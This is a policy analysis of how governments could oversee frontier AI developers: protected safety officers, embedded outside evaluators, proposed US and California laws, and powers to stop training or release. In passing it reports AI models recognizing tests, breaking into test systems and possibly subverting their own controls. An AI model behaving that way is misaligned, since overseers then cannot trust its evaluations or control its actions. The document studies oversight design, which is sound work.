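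The Chinese timetable would also be expensive for Developer A. Two 30-day reviews would take up 60 of the 70 days that Developer A uses its model internally. If the company had to wait before starting internal use, and release slipped by the same amount, the delay would cost $600 million. A developer that changes its models every day would need a much faster procedure for routine work.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

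The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work, because the makers know their aircraft better than the agency does. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who reported to it directly. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose the members, and the FAA supervised them through Boeing's managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

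The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the investigators found no sign that any of them told the agency.

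Pressure may be part of the explanation. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA officials also made serious mistakes and sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers, so replacing the insiders with outsiders would not have fully solved the problem. But the case badly weakens the argument that technical knowledge is enough, because Boeing's employees had that knowledge and it didn't reach the people who needed it.

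Congress changed the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve the unit's members and give them direct access to FAA staff, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough decisions.

### Protections for reviewers and what they cost

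An AI law could give the board committee sole power to appoint the safety officer, set their pay or dismiss them, and require the committee to send the regulator its reasons for a dismissal. EU data protection law already forbids organizations to dismiss or penalize a data protection officer for doing the job. Boeing's managers could still use pay to retaliate, so the law should also protect bonuses and let a wrongly dismissed officer keep any unvested shares. For Developer A's officer, those shares are worth $4 million, or 0.02% of the company's annual revenue.

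The larger cost arises when a company cannot remove an officer whose judgment is poor. If an overcautious officer wrongly paused Developer A's model four times, for five days each, and every pause delayed release, the company would lose $200 million. The law could limit this loss by ending each pause after two days unless the board committee confirmed it. But an officer with good judgment would then also have only two days to convince the directors.

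The law could also require reviewers who object to a decision to write down why, and executives who go ahead anyway to sign a reply. The board would receive both documents, and the regulator could ask for them. At Boeing, a rule like this might have forced someone to explain in writing why a catastrophic test result did not need to go to the FAA. The rule would take little staff time. If 30 reviewers each spent two hours a week on it, the total would be about 3,000 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs.

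The legal cost could be much higher, since victims of an accident could use the records in court. Company lawyers might then advise staff to raise doubts only in conversation, and nervous reviewers might object to everything to protect themselves. Legislators could keep the records out of lawsuits, but that would take away evidence from people the company had harmed.

Finally, the law could give the officer and the reviewers a right to speak to the regulator without their managers' permission or presence. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report a danger, but using them is a drastic step that can end a career. The regulator could hold private meetings every month to make these conversations routine, so that a request for one wouldn't signal a crisis.

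Colleagues might tell the officer less if they knew about these meetings, and each conversation could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The regulator would also need staff who could understand what they heard. A ratio like the FAA's would leave those staff dependent on whatever the company's employees chose to mention.

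## Placing outside examiners inside the company

Even a well-protected safety officer works for the developer. A regulator could rely instead on embedded examiners, who are independent evaluators or government officials working inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit outside evaluators in the fall of 2026, on different terms, and legislators in Washington and California have proposed requiring something similar.

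### What a visiting tester misses

A visiting tester gets a model and a limited time with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, outside teams have tested early versions of the company's models before deployment, using their own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, the capabilities tested included deception, hacking and long autonomous tasks. This can be a good way to measure a model's capabilities, but the testers learn little about how the company is using the model.

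Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version come too late to catch harm during internal deployment, and that models may recognize them as tests. It adds that much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

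Longer visits help only partly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Anthropic later found four break-ins in its own tests, but none happened during that period: one was in January and the others were in April or later.

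An embedded examiner can follow a decision from beginning to end. When Developer A's model broke into well-defended test systems on day 20, an examiner could have read the result in an internal channel that afternoon, asked the engineers what they recommended, and compared this with what the managers decided. A regulator reading the company's report on day 40 would see only the decision. An examiner could also count how many of the monitors' alarms staff read, a figure the company might leave out of its report.

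People inside a company can still miss problems. Anthropic's own staff took seven months to find the January incident, and an examiner who attended meetings but never searched the test logs would have missed it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team employee-like access. The company said it did this because it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories, but it also decides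 what falls into each category.

Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, which sounds broader than the predefined categories in its announcement.

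Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since describing a faster way to train models would help its rivals. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where they would most want to check it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

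OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
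- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

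The table compares the published terms.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Selected models, snapshots, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
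| **METR at OpenAI** | Snapshots and records from one training run; METR sets the priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

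None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Anthropic's terms on access are stronger than OpenAI's. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

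The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement, because those are the models that outsiders know least about. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee. The committee can veto safety-related decisions, so a bad finding could have consequences even if the public never saw it.

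Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about conversations. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company, since employees often know things that nobody has written down.

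Payment varies as well. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and workspace. Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator rule out holding Anthropic's equity or depending on the company financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture meets those criteria less clearly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. The company has set a target of December 15 for a proposal on how governments could support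 embedded evaluators.

### Three proposals to make examiners compulsory

A voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it. Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. Before the team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. California's SB 53 doesn't fill this gap because it doesn't require an outside audit.

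Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would place government evaluators inside the companies. One sponsor promised "an outside set of eyes" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The sponsors have published only an outline so far and are still asking for comments on the text. Many details are undecided, including how long an evaluator would stay at one company.

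The FRONTIER Act would use government-licensed private organizations called independent verification organizations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, each "very large" developer, meaning one that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years, would have to retain one for continuing assessment. The organization could see unredacted records at any time, though the summary doesn't mention basing examiners permanently in the developer's office. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then consider an emergency order. Developers that broke these rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

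To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods. Officials would have to revoke the license if the organization lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The bill makes an exception to the last rule if the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

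The threat of losing its license gives the examining organization a reason to examine the developer carefully. It also gives a nervous organization a reason to recommend every remedy it can think of, so that it can later point to the one that mattered. The developer would then have a long list with no indication of which remedies were urgent.

The bill also gives a private organization a very difficult judgment. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the organization would have to decide, for example, how much useful software justifies a given chance of a pandemic. ARI's blueprint would more sensibly leave that decision to the government.

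The newest proposal is California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would have the state assign evaluators to large frontier developers, according to Newsweek. PYMNTS' *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on December 8 that the auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would have to assess severe threats before internal use as well as before release, so the evaluators would have assessments to check while the model was still private. The bill would also let a state agency suspend training or use. A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk, with independent verification of the figures.

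The state has begun to build a supply of evaluators. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes SB 813, under which the state would set qualifications and standards for verification organizations. CIO Dive's coverage of the signing of the state's AI auditing bills included an expert's view that safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations to check against.

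The three proposals and the existing arrangements differ most in how much control the developer keeps over the examiner.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the examiner? | Who pays? | Who can remove the examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic chose METR | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on it | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, subject to any contract |
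| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI agreed to the pilot and approves the staff | Transluce, except for computing and equipment | The pilot ends after six weeks |
| **SAFE AI Act (outline)** | Presumably the government | Presumably the government | Presumably the government |
| **FRONTIER Act (July text)** | The developer, from licensed organizations | Probably the developer | The developer, probably, by hiring another; officials can revoke a license |
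| **California AB 1** | The state | Not yet clear | Probably the state |

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Some critics worry about capture, where examiners come to see things the way the company does. Gyges points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR published these facts, and later published how much Anthropic had redacted, which is some evidence of honesty, but honest examiners can still give their friends the benefit of the doubt.

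The nuclear power industry has the longest experience with resident examiners. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and normally has at least two at each site. Federal rules require a plant to give them free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. The plant must not warn its staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, so the plants largely pay for their own inspection, but they can't choose or dismiss an inspector.

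An inspector normally leaves a nuclear plant after at most seven years, to limit attachment to the people there. But each new inspector has to learn how the plant works. If that takes six months, it uses about 7% of a seven-year posting and 25% of a two-year posting. Frontier AI developers change their systems far more often than nuclear plants do, so an examiner's knowledge goes out of date quickly anyway. That favors shorter postings, perhaps with overlapping terms so that one examiner can brief the next.

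Resident inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years with inspectors on site. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion, but that its inspections had produced incomplete information. The inspectors had access to the plant, but they also needed to recognize what the visible signs meant.

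The risk of capture is clearer in banking. After the financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University led a confidential review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept teams inside the largest banks. Staff told him that colleagues deferred too much to the banks they supervised. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." These accounts don't measure capture, but they came from the supervisors themselves.

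Economists have since measured some of the effects of supervision, mostly at smaller banks with visiting examiners. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied US banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did for the same bank. The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in the hope of a banking job. The difference seemed to come more from state regulators' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from their smaller budgets.

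This is a mild warning for California, where AI companies are large employers and taxpayers. An evaluator assigned by the state may be independent of Anthropic but still work for a government that wants Anthropic to do well. A federal evaluator could face similar pressure, since President Trump has said he does not want to slow the industry down.

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, studies the effects of US regulators closing some of their local offices. Compared with similar banks in the same places, banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. The loss of local knowledge apparently mattered more than any reduction in examiners' capture by the banks. Banking supervision therefore gives some support to having examiners nearby, provided that someone other than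 the company chooses them and decides when they leave.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay an examiner comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). State rules required polluting plants to have an outside audit each year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client.

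The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent teams revisited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
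4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the independent teams.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants, mostly the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

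The experiment tested the four changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the repeat measurements or the pay. It also dealt with something that two people can measure with the same instrument, whereas two competent examiners might reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Paying examiners to agree would therefore be a mistake. But a second team could repeat a random tenth of the first team's tests, or check a sample of log entries, to see whether the first team had recorded them accurately.

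The FRONTIER Act would let a company hire its own examiner, which seems to have been the most harmful part of the old Gujarat system. The bill has some protections that Gujarat's old rules lacked in practice. An examining organization could lose its license over a bad assessment, and the Comptroller General would report to Congress every year on whether these organizations were independent of the industry. For the separate annual compliance audit, the bill would also bar a developer and its auditor from holding financial interests in each other. But even an auditor with no shares in a Gujarat factory had a reason to want its business again the next year.

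California's AB 1 is closer to the experiment, because the state would assign the evaluators. A pooled fee would not cost much either. If Developer A needed 20 examiners at $500,000 each, it would contribute $10 million a year, equal to one day of the revenue it expects from releasing its model.

### Secrets, scarce people and false reassurance

An examiner with employee-like access is one more person who could leak a secret or lose a laptop. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. It still called both near-misses and spent more on security.

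Having examiners work on the developer's equipment reduces this danger, because the secrets needn't leave the building. METR does this at Anthropic, and Transluce will do it at OpenAI. But examiners will still remember what they have seen, and METR now works with two direct competitors. OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Separate METR teams for each company would also help, but METR would need more people.

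People with the right skills are already scarce. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are assessing, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare (reported by EconoTimes). Evaluators also have to test the software around a model, since good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Suppose six examiners each work 40 hours a week during Developer A's ten-week internal deployment. Their 2,400 hours come to four for each of the 600 engineers using the model, which is enough to investigate a few questions well but not to monitor every engineer.

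Placing a team of 20 at each of the five to ten frontier developers in the United States would require 100 to 200 examiners. That is a modest number for a government agency, but recruiting them would be hard because the developers are hiring from the same small group of researchers. Some evaluation companies also attract buyers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A law could require examiners to wait a year before joining a company they had examined, as US law already does for senior bank examiners, though this might deter some good candidates.

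Limited time and redacted evidence also make it easy to read too much into a clean report. Suppose 10 out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a good examiner catches six of them without flagging any safe ones. Of the 94 models that pass, four are dangerous, or about 4%, compared with 10% before the examination. An examiner captured by the company who passed everything would leave the risk at 10%, but the two examiners' clean reports could look the same.

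The report might even increase the danger if investors, customers or legislators relaxed because of it. Gyges argues that offering METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic giving METR more access than OpenAI gave its evaluators and letting METR disclose the redactions. A more likely problem is that legislators will see six people at Anthropic and conclude that a law is unnecessary. Both sides have tried to discourage that conclusion. Anthropic says its evaluators do not reduce its accountability, and Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public oversight.

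### A checklist for independence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Testing specific claims makes an assessment more useful, but an examiner who depends on the company could still judge those claims generously.

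The checklist below therefore starts with who controls the examiner, followed by what the examiner can do with a bad finding. It covers METR's work at Anthropic and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Does someone other than the developer choose the examiner?** | No | No, although officials decide who is eligible |
| **Is the examiner's income independent of the developer?** | Yes, if Anthropic follows its own criteria | Probably not, but officials see where the money comes from |
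| **Is the examiner safe from removal after bad findings?** | No | Probably not |
| **Can the examiner see internal models and records without special permission?** | Largely | Yes, by law |
| **Does a public authority receive the evidence that the public can't see?** | Anthropic has no legal duty to provide it | Yes, through secure reports to officials |
| **Must the examiner warn the government of grave danger?** | No legal duty | Yes, within 72 hours if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
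| **Does anyone check the examiner?** | Only readers, who can't see most of the key evidence | Yes, the licensing official and the Comptroller General |

METR's arrangement handles funding better than the bill does, but the bill is better at getting bad news to someone who can act on it. Both fail on the appointment and removal of examiners. In METR's case, that may not matter while Anthropic wants scrutiny, but it would matter a great deal if METR found something that threatened an important release.

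Congress could fix most of this by having the licensing official assign an organization to each developer for a fixed term and pay it from a common fund. Random assignment would work less well than it did in Gujarat, because only a handful of organizations could do the work at first. If just three qualified, a developer could build friendly relationships with all of them. In that case, it might be better for the official to also keep a small team of government examiners who could repeat some of the private organizations' tests without warning.

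## Giving an authority the power to stop training, internal deployment or release

An examiner can report a danger, but under all the voluntary arrangements of 2026 the developer still decides what to do about it. Legislators who want someone else to make that decision must give an authority the power to stop the developer. They must also decide at which stage the authority can use that power, how much evidence it needs, and what happens if it doesn't act.

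### Approval, default permission and stop orders

A law can require the developer to get approval before it acts. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would do this for the release of advanced models, as US law already does for selling a new drug or running a nuclear reactor. The developer has to make the case for its model and wait until the authority answers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an early step in this direction, would have made developers above a compute threshold submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before marketing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

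Under permission by default, the developer notifies the authority and waits for a fixed period. If the authority doesn't object in that time, its silence counts as permission and the developer may go ahead. Under a pure stop order, the developer doesn't have to wait, and may proceed until the authority has enough evidence of danger to stop it.

US drug trials are the best-known example of default permission. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. It can start 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. It can also impose one after the trial has started. In a 2016 study of a year of applications,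 Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser found that the agency put about 9% of them on hold.

An AI law could copy this procedure for internal deployment. Developer A would file its test results, its security measures and a list of who would use the model, and could give the model to its engineers 30 days later. The power to stop deployment because information is missing would be especially useful, since officials will rarely be able to prove that a new model is dangerous but can easily see that a company hasn't tested it for hacking.

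A trial also starts with a few volunteers and low doses. Developer A could likewise let 20 engineers use the model on isolated computers during the 30 days, which would produce some of the evidence the authority needs. The comparison works less well after that, because a drug's chemical formula stays the same while a developer may alter its model every day. Drug companies can usually change a trial without waiting another 30 days, once they have told the FDA and an ethics board has approved. A similar rule for AI would need a list of changes that restart the 30-day wait, such as giving the model internet access or much more training.

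Default permission, which lets a company proceed unless the authority objects in time, depends on the authority having enough staff. Until 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act let US companies make a new chemical after 90 days if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hadn't objected. Congress then required the agency to decide on every new chemical. The Government Accountability Office later reported that from 2017 through 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. Under the new rule these delays mostly made companies wait, whereas under the old one they could have let a risky chemical through.

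Stop orders have the opposite weakness, because officials tend to use them late. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard", but health secretaries have almost never used this power. Joseph Califano did so in July 1977 for phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. An FDA advisory committee had recommended withdrawing the drug nine months earlier. A similar delay in stopping an AI company would give it time to do a lot with a model.

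### What the US government did without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a "remarkable shift" in the administration's approach to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Before that, officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI.

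The legal basis for these steps is weak. President Trump's June executive order set up voluntary federal reviews (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), so it doesn't provide one. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to get approval. Officials could try to use more general laws, such as export controls, which let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, including foreign employees of US companies. But these laws are poorly suited to blocking a domestic release, and even less suited to restricting a model that only a company's American staff can use.

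A request needs no legal basis, since the company can refuse. In practice, OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse a government that buys its products, regulates its industry and can cause it trouble in many other ways. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalizes what the administration already does.

Critics objected that the government had not published its criteria. Without them, a developer can't tell what it has to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike. A court would also have trouble reviewing the decision. The informal approach was faster than passing a law, which might have taken Congress years. But a government that doesn't have to explain its decisions can also allow the release of a more dangerous model than the one it held back.

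### How the July FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed stop order in any of the federal proposals. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this part of the bill unique. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, internal use or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

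1. **Warning.** The secretary tells the developer about the problem and gives it a chance to fix it, unless the danger is too urgent for that.
2. **Provisional order.** The secretary can stop the model on a preliminary judgment. The order lasts at most 45 days.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department, which must decide within 30 days. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
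4. **Final order.** The secretary makes a full written finding. This order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the latest facts.
5. **Court.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

Developer A could therefore lose 135 days, or $1.35 billion in revenue, before the secretary had to renew anything. It could shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing on the first day. The department would then have to decide by day 30, and the provisional order would end by day 37 unless the secretary had issued a final order.

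The order can be limited to particular people, purposes or safeguards, so the secretary could ban the model from the internet but let a dozen safety researchers keep studying it. It also covers modified versions of the model and, by default, any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise Developer A could get around the order by using the suspended model to train a new one.

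How hard the order would be to obtain depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that is still months away. Officials could then act against a model that would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, even if nobody had yet tried. But a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the disaster itself to be close.

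Another problem with the bill is that it requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published methods for judging such risks. The department must then use those methods in the assessment. A secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason to publish nothing, which critics complained about in 2026. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

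### How the other proposals compare

Competing proposals appeared almost immediately after the House bill. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on July 23, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By early December, Representative Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had released a discussion draft, and Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act in a December 3 statement carried by Targeted News Service.

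Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the department would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. The broader plan Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes a government power to block risky training.

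The table compares these proposals. A dash marks a detail that press coverage has left unclear.

| Proposal | What can be stopped? | Who decides? | On what proof? | What appeal? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | Development, internal use or release | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgment is enough for up to 45 days | Hearing in the department, then a federal court once the order is final | Enactment |
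| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Dangerous models | The government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | — | — | — |
| **SAFE AI Act, draft** | Release; dangerous models in an emergency; growth in capabilities or inputs | Commerce Secretary; CAISI for limits on growth | Unacceptable danger for release; "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | Sponsors promise due process | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
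| **MONITOR Act** | Release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | None, because the developer needs approval | — | — |
| **Anthropic's leaked draft** | Dangerous models | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk, argued afresh in court | The court decides before any order takes effect | — |
| **Amodei's November plan** | Risky training; use of a much stronger model to build the next one | The government | None for the waiting period; — for blocking training | — | — |

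The MONITOR Act requires the least from the government but applies latest in the development process, so Developer A could use its model internally for the full 70 days before it needed approval. The July FRONTIER Act could apply at every stage, but only if someone told the secretary about a danger in time. The SAFE AI Act combines routine tests before internal deployment with an emergency power, which would make it the most complete of the proposals if Congress shortened the 18-month wait.

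Anthropic's draft would be the hardest to use. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm the model could do without an order. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but the department would need a detailed case of its own, which could take weeks to prepare. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

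### Limits on the pace of development

A stop order applies to one dangerous model. Two of the proposals would also control how quickly a developer moves from one model to the next, because a company that automates its research might produce several generations before anyone has properly examined the first.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

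A limit on inputs is easier to check. Suppose CAISI limited Developer A to a threefold increase in training compute, from 3 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 operations. An inspector could verify compliance from computing records. But if the company's current model had discovered a training method ten times as efficient, Developer A could stay within the limit and still do a training run equivalent to one using 30 times as much compute as the last run with the old method.

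A limit on capabilities covers that case but needs a reliable measure. CAISI might rule, for example, that the length of software task a model can finish may at most double in six months. Developers would again have a reason not to test their models too thoroughly. Using both limits would help, since a developer that got around one might still be constrained by the other. The words "specify ... and adhere to" also leave some doubt about who sets the number. If the developer does, it could choose one too high to ever constrain it, unless CAISI could reject that choice.

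Under Amodei's simpler plan, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. He opposes a general pause, and the company could presumably keep training and selling other models during the wait.

The wait would cost less time than it seems to. Suppose it lasts W days and the new model would make research s times as fast. During the wait, Developer A's staff do W days of ordinary work, which they could have done in W/s days with the model's help. The delay to the successor is therefore:

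W × (1 − 1/s)

If the model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays the successor by 30 days and a 90-day wait by 45 days. If it quadruples the speed, the delays are 45 and about 68 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delay when the model speeds up research most, which is also when a check matters most.

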